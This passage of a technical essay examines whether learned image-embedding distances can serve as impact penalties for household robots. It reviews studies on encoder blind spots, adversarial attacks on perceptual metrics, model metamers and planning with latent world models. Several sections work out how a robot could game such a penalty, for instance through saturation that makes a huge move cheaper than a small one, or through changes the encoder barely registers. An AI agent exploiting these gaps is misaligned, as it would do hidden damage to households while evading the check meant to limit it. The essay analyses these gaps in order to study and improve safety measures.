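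Vera then looked for a single cut-off distance that would reproduce this rise of about 76 percentage points. The best cut-off on any trained encoder gave a rise of 67 points. The gap is small, about one picture in twelve, and the analysis was exploratory. Naming a picture also differs from tolerating a change. But a similar shift seems likely in a home, where people may accept a rearranged shelf after asking a robot for a thorough tidy but object to it if they only asked the robot to pick up one toy.

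None of these collections contains the judgments a designer would need to set a threshold. People would have to look at changes in the robot's own surroundings, knowing its task, and say which changes they would accept.

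## Small changes that matter a great deal

An encoder's distances can match people's judgments for most pairs of pictures and still be small for some pairs that are plainly different. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found such pairs among ordinary, unaltered photographs. They searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, using CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. They looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (a cosine distance below 0.05) and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (a distance above 0.4).

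Tong and colleagues called these CLIP-blind pairs. They inspected the pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 300 questions about 150 pairs. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the differences are easy to see, and the small CLIP distances fail to reflect them.

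The benchmark's pairs come from a search for CLIP's failures, so they show that CLIP misses some differences but not how often. The benchmark also excludes pairs that both CLIP and DINOv2 place close together. The two pictures in each pair are separate photographs, whereas an impact penalty usually compares a room with an earlier or predicted state of the same room. Whether a distance of 0.05 is too small for the penalty to protect anything depends on how far harmless changes move the embedding of that room.

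### Nine kinds of difference

Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to help sort the questions into nine kinds of difference. They built a smaller test, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of each kind and a caption for every picture. An encoder passes a pair if it matches both pictures to the right captions. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs, but the original CLIP passed only 19.3%. Blind pairs can be expected to produce scores below chance, because two pictures with nearly the same embedding tend to match the same caption, and the encoder then fails the pair.

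The table shows average scores for the ten CLIP-type models that Tong and colleagues tested. The last column shows the best encoder from a comparison by Han, Xu and colleagues, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (November 2026).

| Kind of difference | Household example | Ten models, average | Best encoder in 2026, pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a pan handle points | 13% | 4 of 15 |
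| Presence of a specific feature | Whether a socket has its cover | 19% | 4 of 15 |
| State and condition | Whether a vase is whole | 53% | 8 of 15 |
| Quantity and count | How many pills are on the table | 23% | 6 of 15 |
| Position and relation | Whether a candle is under the curtain | 19% | 3 of 15 |
| Colour and appearance | Whether a warning light is red | 57% | 11 of 15 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | Whether a chair has all its legs | 30% | 7 of 15 |
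| Text | What a bottle's label says | 15% | 4 of 15 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera stands | 35% | 9 of 15 |

Most of these differences could matter a great deal in a home, though a penalty should usually ignore viewpoint. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that a single pair moves a category's score by 6.67 points, so individual cells are uncertain. Still, none of the ten models passed more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs. Size alone didn't fix the problem. A model with five billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the original CLIP, scored 33.3% overall, and Tong and colleagues found that larger models and more data helped only with colour and state.

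Other researchers have tried to repair the encoders. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator that redraws a picture from its CLIP embedding. They kept the generator fixed and trained the encoder until the redrawn pictures came closer to the originals, which makes the embedding hold more detail. This raised the original CLIP's score from 19.3% to 32.6%.

Han and colleagues added a comparison requiring a picture redrawn from its own embedding to match the original better than one redrawn from another picture's embedding. Their best encoder passed 56 of 135 pairs (41.5%), five more than SigLIP, the model it started from. Such gains also vary between training runs. When Han and colleagues retrained GenHancer, a rival method, on the original CLIP, it scored 25.2%, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues had reported 31.9%.

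Capturing more detail doesn't always improve an impact penalty, because the encoder may then respond more strongly to details nobody cares about. Training for detail can also weaken the encoder's ability to recognize what a picture contains. Across 26 datasets, one encoder that GenHancer retrained for reconstruction classified only 20.7% of pictures correctly, versus 69.3% with the added comparison.

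### Lost, or only unmatched?

MMVP-VLM tests whether an encoder can match pictures to captions, while an impact penalty compares pictures with each other. An encoder could therefore fail the test even though its image embeddings contain the difference. Researchers disagreed about this in 2025 in the case of attribute binding, the recording of which property belongs to which object. For example, a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle has the same shapes and colours as one of a blue square and an orange triangle. In a kitchen, the difference might be whether the bleach is on the high shelf and the juice on the table, or the other way round.

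Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, gave CLIP computer-generated pictures with two captions each, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. On three datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption 50 to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use weighted sums of an embedding's components, on the image embeddings alone. For each object, such as the cube, a probe predicted its colour or other attribute. The probes were right 95 to 99% of the time on combinations not in their training data, where guessing would have been right 12 or 25% of the time.

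As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record which attributes are present but not which object has them. Probes on these encoders' image embeddings reached only 66% accuracy. CLIP's original image embeddings therefore do record which object has which attribute, and the failure occurs when CLIP compares them with text. A linear transformation of the text embeddings improved the matching without retraining the encoders.

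Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, located the problem in the geometry itself. They listed conditions that an ideal CLIP would meet, and argued that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both the basic content of pictures and attribute binding. They reached the same conclusion for spatial relations and negation. One step in their proof concerns a picture with two objects. To be as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all others, its embedding must be the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length one. If colours also combine by addition, the two pictures of shapes get the same embedding:

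$$\text{orange} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{triangle} = \text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{orange} + \text{triangle}$$

If real embeddings were exact sums of this kind, the probes could not have recovered which colour goes with which shape. However, the proof step requires more than object recognition does. To recognise the objects, an encoder only has to place the picture closer to a square and a triangle than to absent objects. An embedding slightly away from the exact sum can also do that, and the small offset can encode which colour belongs to which shape.

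The probes' success is therefore only partly reassuring for an impact penalty, because a probe may be able to detect a small offset that adds little to the distance between two pictures.

### Information that the distance barely uses

An encoder can retain information that has little effect on the distances between its representations. A probe can multiply a small component by a thousand before using it, while Euclidean distance uses every component at its existing scale.

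Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, found a similar gap with about 1,200 pictures of real objects and of toys, statues, drawings and other look-alikes. They computed the direction in CLIP's space from the average real object to the average look-alike, each time leaving out the category they would test. An image's position along this direction distinguished real objects from look-alikes with 88% accuracy. Yet when they searched for one or the other by cosine similarity, the results often mixed the two. The searches began with text, so some of the mixing may again come from matching pictures with words.

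Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, made the distinction precise. (JEPA is a design in which a network predicts embeddings instead of pixels.) Take the embeddings z and z′ of two pictures chosen independently at random, and describe them by uncorrelated coordinates c₁, c₂ and so on, along directions at right angles to each other. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared differences in these coordinates. The metric leverage of direction j is its average contribution to that sum:

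$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \sum_j (c_j - c_j')^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(c_j - c_j')^2\big] = 2\sigma_j^2$$

where σ_j² is the variance of coordinate j. The factor of 2 arises because both pictures vary. A direction along which embeddings hardly vary has little leverage, even if it contains exactly the information that people care about.

Proposition 4.1 in the same study shows that a linear decoder can recover the state perfectly even when the correlation between latent distance and state distance is arbitrarily close to zero. In the proof's example, the state q, such as the position and angle of a block, has d_q coordinates, each with variance 1. The embedding has d_z coordinates. The last d_q are αq, where α is between 0 and 1, and the others have variance 1 and are unrelated to the state. All coordinates are normally distributed.

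A decoder recovers q by dividing the last coordinates by α. The squared distance between two embeddings is A + α²B, where A comes from the unrelated coordinates and B is the squared distance between the two states. A and B are independent, with variances of 8(d_z − d_q) and 8d_q. The correlation between the latent distance and the state distance is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^2 \operatorname{Var}(B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \alpha^4 \operatorname{Var}(B)}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(B)}} = \frac{\alpha^2 \sqrt{d_q}}{\sqrt{(d_z - d_q) + \alpha^4 d_q}}$$

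As α shrinks, ρ approaches zero, but the decoder still works perfectly. If an embedding has 192 coordinates and the state has 6, the correlation is about 0.04 at α = 0.5. Even at α = 1, when each state coordinate affects the distance as much as any other coordinate, the correlation is only about 0.18, because the 186 unrelated coordinates together contribute far more to the distance than the 6 relevant ones. So a change that matters can have little influence on the distance even when it is not faint, unlike the dial in the fan and heater example.

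The correlation describes random pairs, in which everything varies, but an impact penalty may compare two states that differ only in what the robot did. If the unrelated coordinates stay the same, A is zero and the squared distance is exactly α²B, so larger changes always get larger distances. The weakness returns when the task, the light or the camera also changes the unrelated coordinates, because the part that matters is then a small share of the squared distance.

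### Five simulated tasks

To go beyond a constructed example, Hu and colleagues measured the trained encoders of two latent world models. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its encoder from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM uses existing DINOv2 features. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), moving a jointed arm (Reacher), handling a cube with a gripper (Cube), and navigating two rooms (Two-Room) or a maze (PointMaze). They used rank correlation to compare the squared distance between embeddings with the squared distance between the true states across many pairs of camera frames.

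For LeWM, this correlation was between 0.00 and 0.52. Linear probes nevertheless explained 92% of the variation in the Push-T state and over 99% in Reacher, Two-Room and PointMaze. They explained only 81% on Cube, mainly because they couldn't recover the gripper's rotation reliably. They recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, even though the rank correlation for the whole state was 0.00.

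Hu and colleagues then trained the distance itself. Their method, SCALE, adds a term to LeWM's training:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2,\; \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2\big)$$

At each training step, the method samples 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clips and half from different recordings. Training lowers a loss term by moving the embeddings in a pair apart when their true states are far apart. The true state comes from the simulator and is needed only in training, so the planner still works from images alone. As a control, another version, called Aux, was trained to make the state easy to decode, with no requirement on distances.

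Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation, followed by the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded. The success rates are averages over five search budgets with one of the study's two search procedures.

| Task | LeWM | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.77; 68.3% | 0.70; 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.53; 81.4% | 0.46; 73.3% |
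| Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.56; 70.8% | 0.46; 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.77; 92.7% | 0.85; 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.80; 83.4% | 0.50; 90.4% |

SCALE raised success on every task, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points with the other search procedure. Aux left the correlations almost unchanged and helped less than SCALE on four of the five tasks, which supports the view that planning depends on which information the distance uses.

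The correlation is only loosely related to success rate, though. On Push-T, Aux succeeded slightly more often than SCALE, even though its correlation was 0.18 and SCALE's was 0.77. DINO-WM had the lowest success rate despite a correlation of 0.70. Its error in predicting future embeddings was about eight times LeWM's, and a good distance can't make up for inaccurate predictions.

SCALE is limited as a repair for impact penalties because someone has to supply the true state in training, and it doesn't help with any variable missing from that state. Hu and colleagues chose short lists of variables, such as the positions of the agent and the block and the block's angle. Using the simulator's full state instead made little difference in most comparisons, so the choice of variables may not need much care. But a simulator of a home would have to include the crack in the vase and the solvent in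 the glass before SCALE could make the distance respond to them.

### A distance that stops growing

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, a paper mainly about attacking LeWM with altered images, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) questioned what the low correlation on Push-T means. They redrew 4,000 simulated scenes with one thing changed at a time. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another produced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes, so the block dominates LeWM's distance on this task rather than being almost absent from it.

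The correlation is low because the distance saturates. In pictures 224 pixels wide, moving the block by 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels produces 88%. The blocks in a typical random pair are 51 pixels apart, so for most pairs the distance has nearly levelled off and their order is mostly noise. Bhosikar and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.16 over all pairs, close to the earlier 0.13, but 0.57 among the closest 0.1% of pairs. When they compared only scenes with similar block angles, the correlation was 0.47 for blocks up to about 16 pixels apart and 0.02 for blocks farther apart.

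As the block slides across the table, the embedding's straight-line distance from its starting point soon stops growing because the embedding moves along a curve. The same happens to the distance between a person walking round a circular lake and the place they started. After the block has moved 32 pixels, the straight line from the first embedding to the last has a cosine of only 0.28 with the embedding's initial direction. The detailed measurements cover only Push-T, so they don't explain the correlation of 0.00 on Cube.

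A distance that is accurate near the goal may be good enough for a planner, but an impact penalty based on it is little higher for a very large impact than for a moderate one. Suppose the block is a piece of furniture, and the robot gets a reward of 0.1 for each pixel it pushes the furniture out of the way. The penalty is λ = 10 times the distance, expressed as a fraction of the distance between unrelated scenes, and it never exceeds 10.

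| Furniture moved by | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | 1.6 | 5.9 | −4.3 |
| 32 pixels | 3.2 | 8.8 | −5.6 |
| 200 pixels | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The robot prefers doing nothing to moving the furniture a little, but it prefers moving the furniture across the whole room to either. If the penalty kept growing at its average rate over the first 16 pixels, the penalty for the long move would be about 74 and the robot would leave the furniture alone. Because the penalty saturates, λ must exceed 20 to prevent the long move, and at that level the penalty for even a 16-pixel move is 11.8. Squaring the distance changes the penalties for the shorter moves to about 3.5 and 7.7, and the robot still chooses the longest move.

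LeWM's distance responds well to small movements of the block, the range where Naiff and Goel thought accuracy matters most. But it barely changes as the block moves further, so an agent that has strayed far from the baseline has almost no incentive to return.

Saturation also means that a second change adds little to the penalty after a large one. In the copying experiment, changing only the block's position produced 90% of the average squared distance between scenes, changing only its angle produced 61%, and changing both produced 99%. With λ = 10 and squared distance, turning the block would add 6.1 to the penalty if nothing else had changed, but only 0.9 if the block had already moved. A robot whose task requires one large change, such as clearing a cluttered floor, could then do damage with almost no extra penalty.

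A designer can't fix this by stretching the upper end of the scale. Stretching keeps the distances in the same order, and beyond 16 pixels that order is almost unrelated to how far the block has moved. Retraining the encoder is more promising. SCALE's rank correlation of 0.77 on Push-T comes from random pairs, most of which are probably far apart, so its distance must keep growing over a longer range than LeWM's. The correlation alone doesn't show where SCALE's distance stops growing.

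## What deliberate search finds in perceptual metrics

Tong and colleagues found CLIP's blind spots by sorting through ordinary photographs. Other researchers search more directly, by altering a picture, often pixel by pixel, until a learned distance is wrong. Some of these searches raise the distance between pictures that look the same, and others lower it between pictures that look different.

### Raising the distance between similar pictures

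Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used the 12,227 cases from BAPPS, the collection of small distorted patches, in which everyone had chosen the same image as closer to the reference. For each metric, they altered the image it scored as closer until the metric scored the other image as closer or the alteration reached a limit. In the main attack, no colour value could change by more than about 4 levels out of 255. They checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible, so people's choices would presumably have stayed the same.

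The table's first column of figures gives each metric's agreement with people before the attack. The other columns give the share of its correct choices that the attack flipped.

| Metric | Agreement before | Slight changes throughout | One pixel changed | Changes designed for LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 80% | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | nearly 100% | 31% | 11% |
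| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 33% |

Close agreement with human judgments did not protect a metric from slight changes to the images. LPIPS initially agreed with people more than pixel distance did, but slight changes flipped its choices more than three times as often. DISTS, which Ding and colleagues designed to include the raw picture as an extra layer, resisted slight changes better than the other learned metrics, but changing a single pixel still flipped two thirds of its correct choices.

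The last column gives results for attackers who know nothing about the metric. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered images that fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested them on 18 other metrics and variants. The strongest alterations flipped between 10% and 43% of the metrics' correct choices. On a second collection, where the two images differed more clearly in quality, transferred alterations flipped fewer than 10% for all but one of 19 metrics.

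The share of flips depends partly on how close the two distances were to begin with, so it doesn't show how large a false alarm can become. Kettunen and colleagues searched for the largest LPIPS distance they could produce with a barely visible change to a photograph. When LPIPS used the VGG network, the altered copy ended up 3.1 times as far from the original as two different photographs are on average. With SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it ended up 1.7 times as far.

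A search for false alarms can also start with changes people fail to notice. In *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026), a program altered pictures along directions taken from a network's features and adjusted the size of each change according to viewers' answers. Viewers saw the original and the altered picture for a fifth of a second each, then saw one of them again and said which it was. They were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. A distance that weights both equally would therefore probably produce more false alarms for changes in early features.

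This is not the error that hides side effects. Like the lamp's false alarm, it adds to the robot's penalty instead of lowering it.

### Lowering the distance between different pictures

Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse, altering the image that everyone considered less similar to the reference until LPIPS scored it as the closer one. This worked in 6,758 of the 11,303 cases that the AlexNet version had judged correctly (60%), again with very slight changes. A penalty based on these distances would then favour the outcome that everyone saw as the larger change. But both distances could still be large, so the robot might receive a substantial penalty either way.

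The first attack by Kettunen and colleagues tested how much a picture can change while its distance from the original stays tiny. They made a slightly noisy copy of each of 30 photographs and used the copy's distance from the original as a limit. A search then moved the picture as close as possible to an unrelated photograph without exceeding that limit:

$$\min_x \; \lVert x - b \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a, x) \le \varepsilon$$

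Here a is the original photograph, b is the unrelated one, x is the altered picture, and ε is the distance between a and its noisy copy. Measured in pixels, the altered pictures were on average 16.2 times as far from the original as the noisy copy was with VGG, and 15.2 times as far with SqueezeNet. If the noise had typically changed each colour value by 5 levels out of 255, the search would have changed it by about 80. These are clear misses, because the altered pictures looked completely different from the originals but their LPIPS distance was no greater than a little noise would produce.

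LPIPS can also miss visible differences when nobody is trying to produce a strange picture. Kettunen and colleagues looked for the picture with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to ten noisy copies of the same image. The result looked even less like the copies than a plain pixel average did. When they trained networks to restore damaged photographs, using LPIPS to measure success, some network designs also led to odd solutions.

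### A metric that is harder to fool

Kettunen and colleagues designed E-LPIPS to resist such searches. It puts both pictures through the same random combination of shifts, flips, colour changes and shrinking, computes the LPIPS distance, and averages the results over many combinations. It compares the raw pixels as well as the features from every convolutional layer, and randomly switches off about 1% of the network's units each time. It also replaces max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area, with averaging.

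They repeated the first attack while adding these changes in stages. The search had full knowledge of the defence each time.

| Version of the metric | Pixel distance reached, relative to the noisy copy |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, rotations and swaps added | 10.8 |
| With colour changes added | 6.3 |
| With several picture sizes added | 4.6 |
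| With units switched off at random (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

The stage that included the raw pixels made little difference to the attack. Most of the improvement came from the random transformations. To fool the metric, a picture has to measure as close to the original after every shift, colour change and rescaling, and changes that work on one version usually fail on another.

Similar defences have failed for image classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues think a metric is easier to protect because an attacker has to control all the features it compares, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output. The defence did not reduce agreement with people, which was 69.2% on BAPPS, compared with 68.7% for the VGG version of LPIPS. It needs more computation, though, because a precise E-LPIPS distance requires averaging at least 300 evaluations.

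However, Kettunen and colleagues gave no theoretical guarantee, and the search still moved pictures three times as far as the noise had. E-LPIPS is also not fully resistant to false alarms, since the alterations that Ghildyal and Liu transferred to it flipped 33% of its correct choices on BAPPS.

### Directions that the metric barely registers

Kettunen and colleagues also studied very small changes, to see why LPIPS is so easy to fool. Near a picture x, the distance caused by a small change v is approximately

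$$d(x, x+v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

where H is a matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues describe how steeply the distance rises along a set of directions at right angles to each other. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero is one that the metric barely registers.

The largest eigenvalue was about 112 million times the smallest for LPIPS, and about 25,600 times for a simplified version of E-LPIPS. Because the measured distance grows with the square of the change, we take the square roots of these ratios to compare changes that produce the same distance. A picture can change about 10,600 times as much along the least sensitive direction as along the most sensitive one for LPIPS, and 160 times as much for the simplified E-LPIPS. In the fan and heater example, the robot could turn the dial only 20 times as far as it moved the fan for the same measured distance.

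The spread of the eigenvalues also suggests how common insensitive directions are. Kettunen and colleagues scaled the eigenvalues to have a mean of 1, and their variance was then 422 for LPIPS and 11.6 for E-LPIPS. Suppose, as a simplification, that a fraction f of all directions accounts for the whole distance, each to the same degree, and that the rest have no effect. Then

$$\text{eigenvalue} = \frac{1}{f}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{f} - 1$$

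The measured variances correspond to one sensitive direction in 423 for LPIPS and about one in 13 for E-LPIPS. These fractions are rough because real eigenvalues fall off gradually. Ignoring many directions may be correct, since people also overlook a lot of fine noise, but the first attack shows that some combinations of changes that LPIPS barely registers are obvious to people.

Testing a metric with random noise would hardly reveal this weakness, because a metric can respond consistently to random changes and still barely respond to a carefully chosen one. A random change is spread over all directions at once, so the distance rises at almost exactly the average rate. For a 400-by-400-pixel picture, the typical deviation from that average is only about 4%.

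### Different pictures with identical outputs

LPIPS compares features from several layers, whereas whole-image embeddings usually come from near the end of a network. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) examined how much can change at that late stage without affecting the output. They called a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the content that matters to people changes.

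To find pictures that look different but produce the same outputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can also run backwards, turning its final representation back into a picture. The classifier uses 1,000 numbers from this representation to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, and does not use the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the same 1,000 outputs as the first.

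A distance computed from those outputs would be exactly zero. The ignored numbers still contained the difference, so a distance that used the whole representation could have registered it. The network had ordinary accuracy, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. A search on ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards, also produced pictures with different content and approximately matching outputs.

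Jacobsen and colleagues attributed the problem partly to how classifiers learn. Standard training rewards correct answers, so once a few features are enough to produce them, training does little to make the network use any others. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, placing it in a position that indicated the digit. Two types of network trained on these pictures made no errors on them. When the test pictures lacked the extra pixel, the networks' error rates rose to 74% and 57%, even though the digits were as legible as before.

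A household encoder could take similar shortcuts. If it can recognise a laid table from the tablecloth, it may not learn to register a missing fork. Jacobsen and colleagues added a training term that discouraged the network from leaving useful information in the part it ignored, which lowered the error rate from 57% to 35%. In a harder version, where the background texture indicated the digit, the error rate fell only from 74% to 60%, so the network still relied heavily on the shortcut.

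### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested encoders trained with labels and encoders trained without them. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activity as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. Feather and colleagues started each one from random noise and adjusted it until the activity matched, without trying to make it look different from the photograph.

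The experiment used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and knife. A metamer was included only if the network's activity for it matched the activity for the photograph better than chance, judged against a million random pairs, and the network gave both the same label. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same kind, people recognised about 89% of unaltered photographs.

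For most networks, people could fully recognise the metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition declined from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last ones. This happened in all ten standard vision networks, five of which had learned from larger datasets than usual. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the photographs. Four networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, so the problem isn't limited to networks trained on labels.

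A distance that uses only a late stage of the network registers almost no difference between these metamers and the photographs they match. They are less of a problem for LPIPS, which also compares early stages, where a metamer can still differ from the photograph. A designer could therefore catch many of them by including earlier stages, but the distance would then raise more false alarms when the light or the camera moves.

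Using several encoders may also help. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognise late metamers from standard networks, and that the metamers that were hard for people were mostly hard for other networks too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and produced pictures that were easier to recognise. If a penalty used the largest of several encoders' distances, a robot could avoid it only by finding a change that all of them missed.

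Training on adversarial examples made metamers easier for people to recognise, though those from late layers never became as recognisable as photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, those that best resisted adversarial attacks did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Resistance to false alarms is therefore weak evidence about whether a network misses changes that people notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) even found that increasing this resistance can make misses worse.

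### Nearly blank images

More recent encoders also have misses. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They started from a white picture and changed individual colour values, keeping a change only if it brought the embedding closer to a chosen target. They used only the encoder's similarity score to guide the search. The final pictures looked like blank sheets with a few coloured dots, and on average under 1% of their values had changed.

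A nearly blank picture succeeded if it matched its own target better than 999 other targets. For OpenCLIP, the targets were short captions naming kinds of object, and the pictures succeeded in 94.1% of cases. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one kind of object, and the pictures succeeded in 85.8% of cases. Pictures with the same number of random changes succeeded 0.1% of the time, so the dots worked because of where the search had put them.

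OpenCLIP's higher success rate is less relevant to an impact penalty because it comes from comparing pictures with text. When Gupta and colleagues used image embeddings as targets instead, the success rate on the same 1,000 kinds of object fell to 27.8%. The DINOv3 test compares pictures with pictures, as a penalty would, but ranking first among 1,000 targets doesn't mean the distance is small. The table shows the average cosine distance from the DINOv3 target.

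| Picture | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| White sheet | 1.04 |
| Nearly blank picture after the search | 0.46 |
| Real photographs of the object | 0.42 |

DINOv3 therefore placed, for example, a few dots on a white background almost as close to the average Irish water spaniel as it placed real photographs of the breed. This is a serious error about content, but a robot is penalized for the distance between the current picture and one particular baseline, and 0.46 would normally be a large distance. The model metamers are closer to what a robot would need to hide damage, because they match one particular photograph almost exactly at the chosen stage.

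The nearly blank pictures were also fragile. In a check on 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression reduced OpenCLIP's success rate from 94% to 14% and DINOv3's from 83% to zero. Cropping away the edges reduced both to about 5%. A robot's camera constantly introduces small changes like these, so pictures that work only at exact pixel values would be of little use to a robot. Few of the pictures worked on another encoder, even another version of OpenCLIP.

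A designer can't rely on the search needing a lot of computation, though. With up to 50,000 attempted changes per target, processing 1,000 targets took two to three hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds each. Attacks on real photographs also work, and they sharply reduce the accuracy of both CLIP and DINO.

### What a robot would have to control

A household camera would not normally see noise or coloured dots on a white sheet. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for more natural pictures with an image generator trained on naturalistic images. They took a classifier unit that responds to one kind of object, such as a cup, and looked for pictures that kept its response high while their representations at an earlier stage of the network differed as much as possible from that of a reference picture.

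In one experiment on 77 such units, Tausani and colleagues found pictures that were further from the reference in pixels than two ordinary photographs typically are from each other, but the unit's response fell by only about a third. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed the picture less and could reduce the response more. When they searched for differences in a late layer instead of in the pixels, the pictures they found tended to show the object from another angle or to contain several objects instead of one.

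These changes are closer to what a robot could do in a kitchen, since it can turn a cup round or add a second one. But one unit is only a small part of an embedding, and a fall of a third isn't a perfect match. The late layer also registered the difference, because the search had maximized it there, so a distance that included this layer would have detected the change.

No robot moved an object in any of these experiments. The searches on existing photographs could generally alter every pixel, while a robot moving 20 rigid objects controls only 120 numbers. The simplified model of LPIPS gives a rough estimate of how much this limits the robot. A picture 400 pixels wide and high has 480,000 colour values, so if one direction in 423 is sensitive, about 1,135 are. To make a small change without raising the distance, the robot has to keep the picture fixed along all of these directions, which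 means solving 1,135 equations with 120 unknowns. If the effects of its movements were unrelated to the metric's blind directions, the robot could solve them only by changing nothing.

This supports the proponents' reply that a robot may be unable to reach most blind spots. But moving objects has systematic effects, and encoders often learn to ignore particular kinds of change. Networks trained without labels, for example, commonly learn to treat different crops of the same picture as equivalent. If ignoring a cup's angle helps an encoder recognise cups, a robot may be able to turn the cup without the encoder registering the change, and without solving any equations to find that blind spot.

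A television in the room also changes the count. A screen that fills 60 by 40 pixels of the camera's view has 7,200 colour values, and a robot that could choose all of them would have more unknowns than equations. In the simplified model, it could then always find a change that LPIPS didn't register. The same calculation gives about 38,000 sensitive directions for E-LPIPS, so controlling the screen alone would usually not be enough.

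## What happens when a planner optimises a learned distance

Proponents of learned distances expect a robot that moves objects to miss most blind spots, because it controls far fewer variables than an attacker who edits pixels. Research on robot planning tests a similar claim. The agents in these experiments search hard for actions that make a learned distance small. Most of them are trying to reach a goal, so only some of the results apply to an agent that should limit its impact.

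### How the planner searches

A latent world model consists of an encoder and a predictor. The predictor takes the embeddings of the last few camera pictures and a proposed action, and returns the embedding it expects next. By feeding its own output back in, it can run several steps ahead. Someone supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner scores a sequence of actions by how far the predicted end lies from that picture. LeWM uses the squared Euclidean distance:

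$$C(a_1, \dots, a_H) = \lVert \hat{z}_H - \varphi(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert^2$$

Here ẑ_H is the predicted embedding after the last action, and o_goal is the goal picture. The usual way to find a low-cost sequence is the cross-entropy method (CEM). With the settings released for DINO-WM and LeWM, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve around a first guess.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
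3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Shift and narrow the bell curve to fit those 30.
5. Repeat until 30 rounds are complete, then return the centre of the curve as the plan.

Suppose a door is 4 units to the right, and in the first round the planner draws moves spread around zero. If the best 30 average 3, it draws the second round's moves around 3 with a smaller spread. The robot stands still during the search, and none of the 9,000 candidates is checked against a camera image. The planner can therefore keep a candidate either because it leads to the goal or because a prediction error makes it appear to.

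A plan covers 25 actions. In a flat maze where each action is a push in two directions, a plan consists of 50 numbers, fewer than the 120 that a robot with 20 loose objects controls.

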